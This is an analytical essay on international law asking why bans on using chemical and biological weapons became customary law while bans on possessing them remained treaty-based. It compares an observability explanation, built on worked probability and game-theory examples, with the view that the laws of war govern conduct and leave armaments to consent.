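# Why Bans on Using Weapons Became Customary Law and Bans on Possessing Them Did Not: The Observability Explanation

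## How customary law forms and which weapon bans belong to it

Some rules of international law forbid states to use chemical and biological weapons against an enemy or a population, and others forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile them. The bans on use apply more widely. A state that has joined no treaty on chemical weapons still must not use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that this ban applies to all states and armed groups, including those outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is far less certain whether such a state may keep a stockpile of nerve gas. On the usual account it may, because the bans on possession are in treaties it has not joined.

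Customary law bans firing a gas shell but not possessing one, which looks odd. The reasons for the difference are disputed, and the dispute is largely about how treaty and custom, the two main kinds of international law, come into being.

### Treaty and custom

A treaty, like a contract, binds only the parties that consent to it. States negotiate a text, and each then decides whether to ratify it, a formal act of consent that often needs a vote in parliament. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, a lawyer at the ICRC, explains in *Customary law* (2005), an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, that different treaties therefore apply in different wars, depending on what the states fighting them have ratified. Even the 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts, which by then had more than 160 parties, had limited effect because several states that had fought such wars had not joined it.

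Customary international law, or custom for short, is unwritten law that binds states generally because they follow a practice and accept it as law. A state can be bound without signing anything. A customary rule binds every state, with two exceptions. Some customs hold only within a region or a particular group of states. There is also a narrow exception for a "persistent objector", a state that openly opposed a rule while it was forming and has opposed it ever since.

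The drawback is that nobody can look the rule up, so someone has to establish that it exists. The standard guide for doing so comes from the International Law Commission, a body of independent legal experts that reports to the UN General Assembly. According to the Commission's project summary, *Identification of customary international law*, the work ran from 2012 to 2018, when the Commission adopted sixteen conclusions and the General Assembly took note of them. The conclusions are not binding, but they set out a method that, by the Commission's account, states, courts and most scholars already follow.

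The official test for customary law, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2018), is whether there is "a general practice that is accepted as law." An investigator has to find separate evidence that the practice is general and that it is accepted as law.

The first element is general practice. State practice means what states do, say or deliberately refrain from doing, so far as other states know of it. The Commission lists many forms, including diplomatic letters, votes on resolutions, conduct in connection with treaties, legislation, court judgments, and what soldiers and officials do "on the ground". None of these automatically outranks the others. The conduct of companies and armed groups does not count as practice, though it may help in assessing what states have done. To be general, a practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent,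 but it need not be old or universal. Which states take part matters as well as how many. As Henckaerts explains in the International Review of the Red Cross, a rule cannot become customary law if the states it specially affects reject it. For a rule on blinding laser weapons, those would include the states that were developing such lasers.

The second element, opinio juris, is a state's acceptance that a practice is legally required or permitted, rather than merely convenient. For example, governments almost always receive a visiting president with an honour guard, but a government that left it out would be rude without breaking the law. Evidence of opinio juris can come from public statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence or the terms of treaties. Silence can also be evidence if other states fail to react to a practice over time, when they could have reacted and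 the circumstances called for it.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) requires both elements, treating practice without legal conviction as only a usage and conviction without practice as "mere aspiration". The commentaries cite the Asylum case, in which the International Court of Justice rejected a claim that regional custom let a state granting diplomatic asylum decide on its own how to classify the refugee's offence. The Court found so much contradiction and political expediency in what states had done and said that it could discern no settled usage.

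### Why bans are a hard case

States comply with a prohibition mostly by doing nothing, so their compliance leaves much less evidence than compliance with a rule that requires action. The International Law Commission acknowledges that affirmative practice may be hard to find for prohibitions, and that cases about them are likely to depend on whether states accept their own inaction as legally required.

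A state that has never used nerve gas may think that the law forbids its use. It may also have no nerve gas, no war to use it in, or generals who consider it unreliable. Because abstention alone doesn't show which reason applies, it counts as practice only when it is deliberate. For the same reason, on the usual view, conduct that a state keeps secret does not count.

When a state breaks a supposed rule, the breach confirms the rule if other governments condemn it or if the state denies the act instead of claiming a right to it. Henckaerts draws this principle from the case law of the International Court of Justice and considers it particularly relevant to the laws of war, where rules often have strong support but are repeatedly violated. Violations of a ban can therefore provide evidence for it, provided that others find out and respond.

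According to the International Law Commission, a practice is also more likely to reflect a sense of legal duty when it runs against a state's clear interests or burdens it considerably. Few things burden a military more than destroying its own weapons, but the destruction of chemical and biological weapons is weak evidence for a customary ban on possession because states have mostly done it under treaties that required it. Complying with a treaty shows that a state keeps its promises, but much less about what it thinks the law would require of a state that had made no such promise.

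Treaties can still contribute to custom in three ways under the UN General Assembly text. A treaty may write down an existing custom, settle one that was beginning to emerge, or lead to a new one if states generally adopt its rule as a practice they regard as law. The same conclusion adds that a rule may appear in any number of treaties without being custom. Wide membership alone therefore proves little. It even makes custom harder to prove, because fewer states remain outside the treaty whose behaviour could show that they feel bound without it.

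### What the treaties and the Red Cross rules cover

Three treaties deal specifically with chemical and biological weapons. The customary rules in the table come from a 2005 ICRC study.

| Instrument | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (signed 1925, in force 1928) | Use in war of chemical and bacteriological weapons | 146 parties (April 2025), in relation to one another |
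| Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature 1972, in force 1975) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological and toxin weapons | 189 parties (2026) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (opened for signature 1993, in force 1997) | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | The vast majority of states |
| Customary rules 72, 73 and 74 in the Red Cross study | Use of poison, biological weapons and chemical weapons | All states, and armed groups in civil wars |

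The Geneva Protocol is a weaker promise than its reputation suggests. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) traces this weakness to the clause in which the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". If one party attacks another with gas, the victim may respond with gas. A party also has no obligations under the Protocol to an enemy that never joined, which in 1925 included colonies and insurgents as well as non-member states. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations when they joined, in effect promising only not to use gas first.

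The Protocol did not limit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. It could hardly have done so while leaving room for retaliation in kind, because states could only retaliate with gas if they had it.

The Geneva Protocol was meant to bind more than the states that joined it. Its preamble, as reproduced by NTI, states the aim that the prohibition should be "universally accepted as a part of International Law". That aim has largely been met for the ban on use. Zanders writes that most countries and legal scholars now regard the Protocol as part of customary law, so that it binds states that never ratified it.

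The two later treaties also banned possession, but only for their parties. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, quotes the convention's central undertaking "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain the forbidden items. Those words remove reciprocity as a condition, so a party stays bound whatever its enemy does. The ban covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". A vaccine laboratory may therefore lawfully hold the same microbe that would be illegal in a weapons plant. The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

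The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers everything that comes before the use of the weapons, but does not list use itself among the acts it forbids. The ICRC explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned use. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both possession and use.

Eight states remain outside the Biological Weapons Convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. These are the states for which a customary ban on possessing biological weapons would make a practical difference today. It would also matter for any party that withdrew, since leaving a treaty does not release a state from customary law.

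Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also binds non-members. It requires all states to pass laws that stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This duty comes from a Council decision, not from custom, and it does not cover a government's own stocks.

The Red Cross study is the best-known attempt to write down the customary laws of war. An international conference of governments and Red Cross societies asked for it in 1995, and the ICRC spent nearly ten years on it, counting military manuals and official statements as practice alongside behaviour on the battlefield. Henckaerts sets out the results in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. Seventeen of the rules, numbers 70 to 86, concern weapons. All of them govern use or its aftermath, and none forbids a state to develop,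 produce or own a weapon. Rule 73 is typical: "The use of biological weapons is prohibited." Rule 74 does the same for chemical weapons, and other rules address the use of expanding bullets, booby-traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The three rules on landmines require a state to lay them with care, record where they are and clear them afterwards.

That is not a finding that possession is lawful. The study covered the law that applies in armed conflict and was not designed to test every treaty rule for customary status, so a ban on peacetime stockpiles could have fallen outside its subject.

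*Biological Weapons (Rule 73)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) even uses states' belief that biological weapons should not exist as a premise for a rule about their use. It begins with the 37 states that had reserved a right to retaliate when they joined the Geneva Protocol. By the time of the study, 17 had withdrawn the reservation, and 18 of the other 20 belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they could not lawfully have the weapons to retaliate with. That left Angola and Israel, and only Israel is still on UNODA's list of states outside the Convention. *Rule 73* then concludes from three decades of efforts to eliminate biological weapons that states believe these weapons "should not exist" and therefore must not be used in any circumstances.

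As the law is usually stated, custom forbids every state to use chemical and biological weapons, while the duty not to possess them rests mainly on treaties and binds the parties to those treaties. Some lawyers argue that custom now bans possession as well, but the competing explanations try to account for the difference as usually stated.

One explanation is that other states can see a weapon being used, attribute the act to someone and condemn it, whereas giving up a weapon happens quietly and is hard to check. Another is that the laws of war govern how states fight and leave the size and content of their arsenals to agreements that each state is free to refuse. The third is that states accepted a general ban on using weapons they had little wish to use, but wanted to keep a stock in case an enemy used them first.

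## The case that visibility made the difference

The visibility explanation starts from the fact that using a weapon is usually harder to hide than possessing one. A gas attack leaves casualties, and usually survivors who can describe it, while a country that has hidden a stockpile well looks from abroad much like a country that has none.

In its strongest form, the argument makes three independent claims. A practice counts towards custom only if other states know of it. When states learn of a breach, they protest, and their protests record what they take the law to be. When they know who committed the breach, they can punish it, which gives every state a reason to comply. All three claims favour bans on use, because use is easier to observe than possession.

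Lawyers worked out the rules behind the first two steps in general studies of custom, silence and secret warfare. The economist George Norman and the lawyer Joel Trachtman modelled the third. None of them was trying to explain the difference between using a weapon and owning one, so applying their work to chemical and biological weapons goes further than they did.

### Other states have to know

The International Law Commission counts a practice that other states know about, even if the general public does not. The International Law Association's *Statement of Principles Applicable to the Formation of General Customary International Law* (2000), drafted by a committee of scholars and practitioners, sets a stricter test. An act counts only if the state has made it public or told at least one other state about it. An internal memorandum is not practice, even after the archives open decades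 later, although it may then show what the government believed. A secret physical act, such as bugging an embassy, probably does not count either, even if others discover it, unless the state defends it as lawful.

The reason is that the committee thinks custom forms through claim and response. Suppose a state announces that foreign warships may not pass through its coastal waters, and another state sends a warship through without asking. The second state has implicitly claimed a right of passage. If the first state doesn't protest, it may have conceded that right. These moves work only because each state can see what the other does, so a state that acts in secret makes no claim for others to answer.

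The two tests give different results when everyone knows about an act but the responsible state denies it. Aronsson-Storrier, in *Publicity in International Law-Making*, a book on covert uses of force, attributes some of the confusion to how little support the publicity rule was given. The International Law Association's committee cited no sources for its rule, and its records contain no discussion of publicity before the rule appeared. The Red Cross study of customary law requires practice to be public so that other states can react, yet it accepts a confidential message to the Red Cross, which other states never see. Aronsson-Storrier would replace the single idea of publicity with two requirements, that other states know of the act and that the acting state acknowledge it. The book's chapter *Customary International Law and the Requirement of Publicity* (2020) links acknowledgement to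 how a state communicates its view of the law, and public knowledge to how others learn of the act and react.

A gas attack that the attacker denies is publicly known but unacknowledged. Under the stricter tests of state practice, the attack does not count as practice, so it does not weigh against the ban and can add to the law only through how other states respond. A secret stockpile is neither known nor acknowledged, so no state responds to it.

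A hidden stock of nerve gas, though, reveals little about what its owner thinks the law is. Among the reasons scholars give for leaving covert acts out of custom, Aronsson-Storrier lists Anthony D'Amato's suggestion that a state which hides an act does not believe it is acting lawfully. She responds in the book that states also hide operations to protect their strategy, avoid diplomatic trouble or keep a trading relationship. Armies also conceal plenty of weapons that no rule forbids.

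A customary ban on possession would also need a general practice of not possessing. This is harder to establish because abstention has to be deliberate, and the International Law Commission warns against assuming that it was. The classic example is the Lotus case of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas. States had generally left prosecutions after such collisions to the country whose flag the ship flew, but the Permanent Court of International Justice would not infer a legal duty from that. The International Law Association explains that the states might have had other reasons for holding back. It contrasts this with a state that announces it will prosecute a foreign diplomat, receives a protest and then drops the case, which makes its abstention much easier to interpret.

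*Third report on identification of customary international law*, by the Commission's rapporteur on custom (Wood, 2015), borrows the term "ambiguous omission" for inaction that nobody can clearly connect to a sense of legal duty. The report also cites the Red Cross study's advice to look for some sign, when practice consists largely of abstention and silence, that the abstention rests on a legitimate expectation of the international community.

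Not using gas can be ambiguous too, but if an army known to have gas is losing a war and still does not use it, its enemies can see the restraint, even if they cannot see the motive. No comparable situation reveals that a state has chosen not to possess gas. Other governments cannot easily tell whether it has a stockpile, and if it has none, they cannot tell whether it decided against having one or never considered it.

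Official statements count as practice, so a ban on possession could still emerge in principle, without anyone inspecting stockpiles, if enough governments announced that they had no such weapons and considered them illegal. Judges have relied heavily on official statements before, for instance in the Tadić case of 1995, partly because they could not find out what troops were doing. Anyone who defends the first step has to explain why such declarations would not be enough. The best answer is probably that custom needs evidence of conduct as well as of belief, and a declaration nobody can check is weak evidence of conduct.

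### What silence proves

The fact that no violation has come to light is informative when somebody competent has looked for one. *The Logic of Absence in Customary International Law* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants to rent a flat and hires a specialist to check it for cockroaches. If the specialist finds none, that is good evidence that there are none. It would be a fallacy to conclude the same thing just because the tenant hadn't noticed any.

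An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the quality of the search matters. Suppose one state in five violates a ban, so the prior probability of a violation is v = 0.20. Other states detect a real violation with probability p, which is 0.90 for use and 0.20 for possession. They also mistakenly detect a violation in a compliant state with probability f = 0.02.

Now take a state about which nobody has raised an alarm. It may be a violator that escaped notice, which happens with probability v(1 − p). Or it may be innocent and have drawn no false alarm, which happens with probability (1 − v)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a quiet state is a violator is the share of quiet states that are undetected violators:

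v(1 − p) / [v(1 − p) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

For use this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.784), or about 2.5 per cent. For possession it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.784), or about 17 per cent. The same numbers give the chance that an alarm is correct, vp / [vp + (1 − v)f].

| Invented example | Use | Possession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a violation | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a hidden violation after silence | 2.5% | 17% |
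| Expected hidden violators among 190 quiet states | about 5 | about 32 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 92% | 71% |

When there are no reports that a state has used a weapon, the suspicion that it has done so falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but a lack of reports about possession hardly reduces the suspicion of possession. A lawyer trying to show that states generally abstain from possession would therefore have to allow for some 32 hidden stockpiles without knowing where they were. The International Law Commission quotes the International Court of Justice as requiring practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", which would be difficult to claim with that many possible exceptions.

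The example assumes that the prior chance of violation and the false-alarm rate are the same for use and possession, and that every government has the same information. More importantly, it assumes that observers look only once. A stockpile can exist for decades, whereas a gas attack may be over in hours, so observers have more chances to find the stockpile. If each year brought an independent look with the same 20 per cent chance of detection and 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten years without an alarm would lower the estimated probability of a stockpile to about 3 per cent, almost as low as for use. But the looks may not be independent, because a bunker that escaped notice last year may well escape notice this year for the same reason. The real detection record could look quite different from these figures.

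### Protests put the law on record

Governments seldom state their views on a legal rule unless something, such as a breach, prompts them to. The International Law Commission treats diplomatic protests as a form of practice. It also treats protests that call another state's conduct unlawful as express statements about the law, which are the clearest evidence of opinio juris. One conspicuous gas attack can therefore prompt many governments to record legal views they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

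The attacker's reply can add to the record, either as a denial or as an admission that appeals to an exception. The International Law Commission quotes the International Court of Justice as saying that such an appeal tends to confirm the rule, whether or not the exception applies. A government that says it used gas only in retaliation, for example, has conceded that it needed an excuse.

A prohibition therefore benefits from occasional, visible violations. If nobody ever used gas, governments would have fewer occasions to say that using it was illegal. Secret stockpiles give them no such occasion until somebody finds them. Even then, governments might hesitate to accuse anyone if, as in the invented figures, 29 per cent of alarms about possession are false, compared with 8 per cent of alarms about use.

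A government's silence amounts to acceptance only if it lasted and the government was able to react and had reason to. Wood uses the term "qualified silence" for this. He explains that the conduct should usually have affected the silent state's rights or interests, and that the state must have known of it or should have known. In the 1951 Fisheries case, Britain had not contested Norway's way of drawing its sea boundaries for more than sixty years. The Court held this against Britain because the facts were well known and Britain had its own interest in the North Sea.

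*State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026), an address to government legal advisers, explains that silence has no legal meaning by itself but acquires one when another state has made an assertive, definite and consistent claim about what the law is, and the silent state had reason to object. The clearer and more widespread the claim, the more readily lawyers can assume that other states knew of it, and the less time has to pass before silence acquires that meaning.

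The requirement that other states know of a claim can be hard to meet even when the claim is in writing. States that use force in self-defence must report it to the UN Security Council by letter. In Azaria's view, Council members should know of the letter once it is available online, but lawyers cannot presume that other UN members know of it until the UN Secretariat has published it in its digest of Council practice. If a letter to the UN can fail to meet the requirement, a stockpile that appears only in the intelligence files of two or three governments certainly fails to meet it.

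A secret stockpile fails these tests almost completely, because its owner makes no claim about the law and other states do not know the stockpile exists. Wood quotes the lawyer Michael Akehurst, who thought that acts other states could not have been expected to know about carry "very little weight", and that those states' failure to protest proves nothing. Their silence therefore does not show whether they think stockpiling is legal. Secrecy can explain why no customary ban on possession formed, but it does not create a customary right to possess.

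Hidden breaches may still do some harm to a rule. Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, discussed this in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, an article on covert force that Anderson (2015) introduced on the website Lawfare. Perina suggests that breaking a rule covertly may damage it less than breaking it openly, because the covert act sets no precedent. But unacknowledged conduct also casts doubt on whether states feel bound, and over time the rule may fall into disuse. A state that believes its covert conduct is lawful also gives up the chance to argue for its view and leaves others to shape the law. If this applies to weapons, rumours of secret arsenals would not establish a right to have them, but would make it harder to believe that anybody considers them forbidden.

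The second step has a weakness, because governments have reasons besides visibility to protest more about use. The International Law Commission treats a state's failure to protest as particularly significant when the state knows of concrete action that has an immediate negative effect on its interests. A gas attack on another country gives that country strong reason to protest, while a stockpile may frighten neighbouring countries but has not yet injured anyone.

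It is unclear whether states further away even have a duty to respond. Azaria asked government lawyers whether third states should be expected to object when somebody proposes a new exception to the ban on force, which every state owes to all the others. They disagreed, and some did not know. Azaria would want further evidence before treating a distant state's silence as acceptance. So even a stockpile in full view might draw few protests, and the fact that it had harmed nobody would then explain the silence better than a lack of information.

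### A known culprit can be punished

A state that gains a great deal from breaking a rule may put up with protests, so the third step is about retaliation. *The Customary International Law Game*, by Norman and Trachtman, replies to the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had argued that customary law does not affect what states do. The paper aims to show that it plausibly could, even with no court or police force to make states comply.

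The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, two cooperating states get 3 each and two defecting states get 2 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two states that played only once would both defect, but states that expect to keep playing, with no known final round, can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other has done before.

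Norman and Trachtman reject tit-for-tat retaliation, in which a state answers each defection with one of its own, because the injured state would be tempted to accept a promise of better behaviour instead, and because a single breach could lead the two sides to take turns defecting indefinitely. That leaves two strategies. Under the grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good, which is simple but wasteful, and both sides will want to renegotiate. Under penance, the offender has to cooperate for a while as the other side defects, before normal cooperation resumes.

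Either strategy can keep states compliant if the states are patient enough. Economists measure patience with a discount factor. A factor of 0.75 means that a payoff one period ahead is worth three-quarters as much as the same payoff now, and a factor of 1 means that it is worth just as much. Norman and Trachtman's "Patience Condition" requires states' discount factors to exceed a critical level.

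They name eight things that affect whether custom works:

- the value of cooperating compared with defecting
- the number of states
- how the payoffs change as more states join
- the information states have about compliance and defection
- patience
- how long the states expect to deal with one another
- how often they do so
- what other relationships they have

Their discussion of information fits the visibility argument well. A state may be unable to retaliate selectively because it does not know who committed the violation, as with pollution at sea or a terrorist attack. They add that getting this information may be trivial in some areas of custom and difficult in others.

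The formal model, however, leaves this out by assuming "perfect information." Norman and Trachtman think the assumption reasonable because they also assume that only the injured state retaliates. Many states would have to overcome information problems before they could retaliate together. Because visibility never varies in the model, it cannot show that poor visibility prevents custom. The model is also mainly about how customary rules are enforced, and less about how states establish them. It bears on the formation of custom only because custom requires general practice, which a rule that nobody obeys will not have.

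Retaliation by the injured state alone works well against gas attacks, because the victim knows it was attacked and often knows who did it. It works poorly against stockpiling, which causes no injury that would alert another state.

### When compliance pays

Suppose detection is imperfect in a game of this kind. Let R be what a state gets in each period when both sides comply, T what it gets in a period when it alone violates the ban, and P what it gets in each period after cooperation has collapsed, with T > R > P. The discount factor is d. Both sides play the grim trigger, but the other side detects a violation and attributes it correctly only with probability p.

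A state that always complies gets R now and in every later period. Since d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d), that is worth R + dR/(1 − d) today. A state that violates the ban once gets T now. With probability p the other side catches it, and it gets P from then on. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it goes back to getting R. That is worth

T + d[pP + (1 − p)R] / (1 − d)

Compliance pays when it is worth at least as much as a violation. The payoffs after an undetected violation cancel out, which leaves

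dp(R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

On the left is the expected cost of getting caught, and on the right the immediate gain. Solving for p gives the minimum chance of detection:

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / [d(R − P)]

With another set of invented numbers, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, the threshold is (2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 2) = 0.25. Lasting compliance is worth 15 under either ban. The ban on use holds with detection at 90 per cent, because violating it once is worth only 9.8, while the ban on possession fails with detection at 20 per cent, because violating it once is worth 15.4. Violating the use ban repeatedly does not help either, because the state faces the same choice each time.

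If detection is perfect, p = 1 and the condition becomes d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is a patience condition for the grim trigger. The critical discount factor is then 0.50. It rises only to 0.53 with a 90 per cent chance of detection, but to 0.83 with a 20 per cent chance. A ban is still possible when visibility is poor, but states must be much more patient.

The possession ban fails narrowly. It would hold if the discount factor were 0.85 or if a harsher punishment lowered P from 1 to 0.5. States could punish more harshly because they deal with one another in many areas and can retaliate in trade or diplomacy for banned weapons they discover. Norman and Trachtman cite work by the economist Hitoshi Matsushima on firms that compete in several markets, which found that contact across markets can substitute for perfect information. A ban that is hard to monitor could therefore survive if the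 few violators who were caught lost enough in other areas.

The formula also makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that retaliation is certain and permanent, and that a violation does not show up in the other side's own payoffs, which is plausible for a stockpile but much less so for an attack. It also assumes no false alarms. Allowing the earlier 2 per cent would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.29, because innocent states would sometimes lose the benefits of cooperation too. The biggest simplification is that T, R and P are the same for use and possession. There is no reason to expect this, since holding gas in reserve and firing it at an enemy offer a state different benefits.

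States can also set up institutions to make compliance easier to observe. Norman and Trachtman discuss research on medieval merchants, who relied on private judges to find out which traders had cheated, and ask whether international courts and campaign groups might do something similar for states. For weapons, the obvious counterpart is an inspectorate. But states generally set up inspectorates by treaty, and compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of custom, so inspections make possession easier to observe without doing much to prove a customary rule. This is perhaps the strongest point in favour of the visibility explanation. Any success in monitoring stockpiles will therefore tend to appear as treaty law.

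### When visibility would count as the cause

Even if all of this is right, visibility may not have caused the difference in the law. Unlike possession, use happens in war and has victims, and its military value is different. Any of these differences could have produced the same pattern.

In the second worked example, the possession ban fails because p is too low, but it would also fail if T were high enough. With R, P and d as before, a T above 11 defeats the ban even if every violation is detected. In either case, an outside observer would see states that do not accept a ban on possession. To show that visibility made the difference, one has to show that states would have accepted the ban if they could have monitored it.

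The most direct evidence would come from cases of visible possession or hidden use. If visibility is the cause, possession that everyone can see should lead states to protest in legal terms and begin to generate a customary ban. Use that is easy to hide or hard to attribute should produce weak custom or none, which espionage and cyber operations could help test. If customary law bans hidden use but not visible possession, the explanation is seriously doubtful.

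Stockpiles that states admitted to having are an especially hard test of the observability explanation. Other governments knew about these weapons and could react to them. If they said nothing, or objected that the weapons were dangerous but not that they were illegal, ignorance cannot be the reason. Defenders of the explanation could account for a few such cases by arguing that custom needs reliable information about most states, not just the candid ones, but many such cases would refute it.

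If visibility made the difference, governments should also have cited the difficulty of checking as a reason for refusing a general duty not to possess weapons, and become more willing to accept one as detection improved. Protests should have followed discoveries and come from states with nothing else at stake. Norman and Trachtman recommend studying areas where custom never developed, such as the missing duty to extradite criminals. The missing ban on possession is another example, but a single missing rule can fit several theories. To distinguish the visibility explanation from the others, we would need a set of bans with similar military stakes and similar victims, of which only those that states could monitor became custom.

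## The view that the laws of war judge conduct and leave armaments to consent

A simpler explanation for the difference between use and possession needs no assumptions about who could see what. The laws of war cover what soldiers do to other people in a war. According to Zanders, they always tie restraint on a weapon to the military objective it supports. A lawyer can't weigh harm against military objective for a gas shell in a depot, because the shell has hurt nobody and isn't yet serving any objective. A different part of the law covers how many shells a country keeps in peacetime, and it lets each state arm itself as it likes unless it has agreed otherwise.

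On this view, the law permits a state to own any weapon it has not agreed to give up. This poses a difficulty for the observability explanation, because if possession was lawful all along, a better view of foreign arsenals would only have shown governments that other states were exercising a right.

### The Nicaragua judgment

The main authority for the permissive rule is one paragraph in a case about a different issue. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its ports and for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting its government. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 after losing on jurisdiction, so nobody presented its side at the later hearings. The judges considered the reasons American politicians had given in public, including Nicaragua's ideology, its alliances and a military build-up that the politicians thought was excessive and showed aggressive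 intent.

In paragraph 269 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to consider whether Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive. It held that no rules limited "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except those the state had accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this was true of all states. The Permanent Court of International Justice had started from a similar principle in the Lotus case of 1927, when it held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed.

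The American government was complaining about Nicaragua's arms build-up, so it was hardly a secret. The Court still found no rule against it, and ignorance of the build-up can't be the reason.

The Nicaragua case was a fairly easy one, though. The United States objected to the quantity of Nicaragua's arms, and a limit on quantity would be a strange customary rule, because custom normally applies equally to all states, and states differ in size and in neighbours. A ban on possessing nerve gas doesn't have that problem. The judges cited no state practice in the paragraph, and they did not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for eleven years.

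The words "or otherwise" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a limit binds only a state that has individually accepted it, which is more than custom usually requires, since silence can be enough. On a looser reading, custom is one of the other ways of accepting a limit, and the judges were only reporting that no such custom existed in 1986. The strict reading would rule out a customary ban on possession for any state that had not agreed to it, while the looser one leaves room for a ban to develop. The paragraph is too short to settle which the judges meant.

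Diplomats separated conduct from armaments long before 1986. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, according to Zanders, the subcommittee on aircraft thought the number of military planes could not be limited effectively, and proposed that the rules of warfare govern their use. The same conference did limit battleships. *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, a speech by a former senior US arms control official (Ford 2021), describes how the major naval powers fixed ratios between the tonnages of their fleets.

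A battleship is probably about the hardest weapon to hide. Yet the limits on battleships were a bargain among the few powers that signed, and they weakened when Japan walked out of the London naval talks in 1936. Visibility may have helped those states make a treaty, but it did not turn the limits into customary law. However, these too were limits on quantity rather than bans on possession.

### Acts with victims

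The legal division has a moral counterpart. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces how using gas became something a civilised state does not do. He thinks the weapon's cruelty is not enough to explain this, and attributes much of it to historical accident, including the decision by states to ban gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them. For a long time, the taboo he describes applied to gassing people. If people condemn acts because of their victims, a drum of mustard gas in a warehouse is frightening but does not provoke the same outrage, because it has not hurt anyone.

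Casualties alone can't explain the taboo against gas. Zanders reports that Britain officially counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed in the First World War, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. A 1935 American article claimed that 24 per cent of US soldiers wounded by shrapnel or bullets had died, compared with 2 per cent of those wounded by gas. Advocates of chemical warfare used such figures to argue that gas was the humane choice. If outrage depended only on the number of dead, we would expect states to have banned shrapnel first. The moral argument can explain why people condemned use more than possession, but we need something like Price's history to explain why they singled out gas.

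The explanations are hard to compare because the victims whose suffering makes an attack wrong are also evidence that it happened. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), for example, noted that only a medical examination of the victims could prove the use of some volatile gases, such as phosgene.

Elihu Root, the former US secretary of state who presented the Washington treaty's ban on gas in February 1922, relied on both ideas. He admitted that states might break the rule under the stress of war, but expected public opinion to punish them. He conceded that public opinion could be "confused and ineffective" when the facts were in dispute, but thought it would be decisive when the rule was simple and rested on basic ideas of humanity. Root's argument thus depended on people feeling that a wrong had been done and agreeing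 on the facts. An open display of gas shells would meet only the second condition, because it would make the facts clear without hurting anybody.

A few old rules did condemn possession even when no one had been harmed. Zanders mentions a pledge by German gunners in the late fifteenth century not to make or use poisoned balls. In the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, France and the Holy Roman Empire banned poisoned bullets and promised to punish any of their own soldiers found with them. That rule may have covered possession because an officer could check for the bullets by searching a soldier's pouch. But these rules applied to individual soldiers and did not limit what a king could keep in his arsenal, which is what supporters of the permissive rule would expect.

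### The Baxter paradox

Once most states have joined a treaty against possessing a weapon, it becomes very hard to show that customary law also forbids possessing it. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described this problem in 1970, and it is now named after him.

Suppose there are 100 states and none has nerve gas. If 10 have joined a treaty banning it, the other 90 are doing without it although no treaty obliges them to, which could be useful evidence of a custom. If 95 have joined, only 5 states can provide that evidence, even though the world is just as free of nerve gas. A single exception would also matter more. If one state outside the treaty turned out to have a stockpile, the share of outsiders that abstain would fall to 99 per cent in the first case and to 80 per cent in the second.

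The conduct of the 95 parties does not help show a customary rule, because they may simply be keeping their promise. *Baxter's Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force* (Pobjie, 2024) explains that the International Court of Justice reasoned this way in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, which concerned seabed boundaries. The court discounted conduct that states had probably adopted with the treaty in mind, even if the treaty was not yet in force. It also declined to infer that a state outside the treaty felt legally bound merely because that state had acted consistently with it.

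The real numbers for biological weapons are more extreme than the hypothetical ones. Four of the eight states that are not party to the Biological Weapons Convention have signed it, so arguably they too are acting with the treaty in mind. It would be odd to base a rule for the whole world on whether the other four possess biological weapons.

Some lawyers think the problem is overstated. Pobjie quotes James Crawford, who doubted that it was a genuine paradox, and Hugh Thirlway, who calls it an inconvenient fact that is merely counter-intuitive. A party can also avoid the problem by stating that it considers the rule binding apart from the treaty. Enabulele (2023), in *Customary International Law through Treaty Consensus*, argues that when a vast majority of states join a treaty, their practice under it becomes the general practice, whatever the few outsiders do. But Enabulele makes an exception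 for rules that began in a treaty, which can bind outsiders only if the outsiders' own conduct justifies it. This exception seems to cover the modern ban on possession, which began in treaties.

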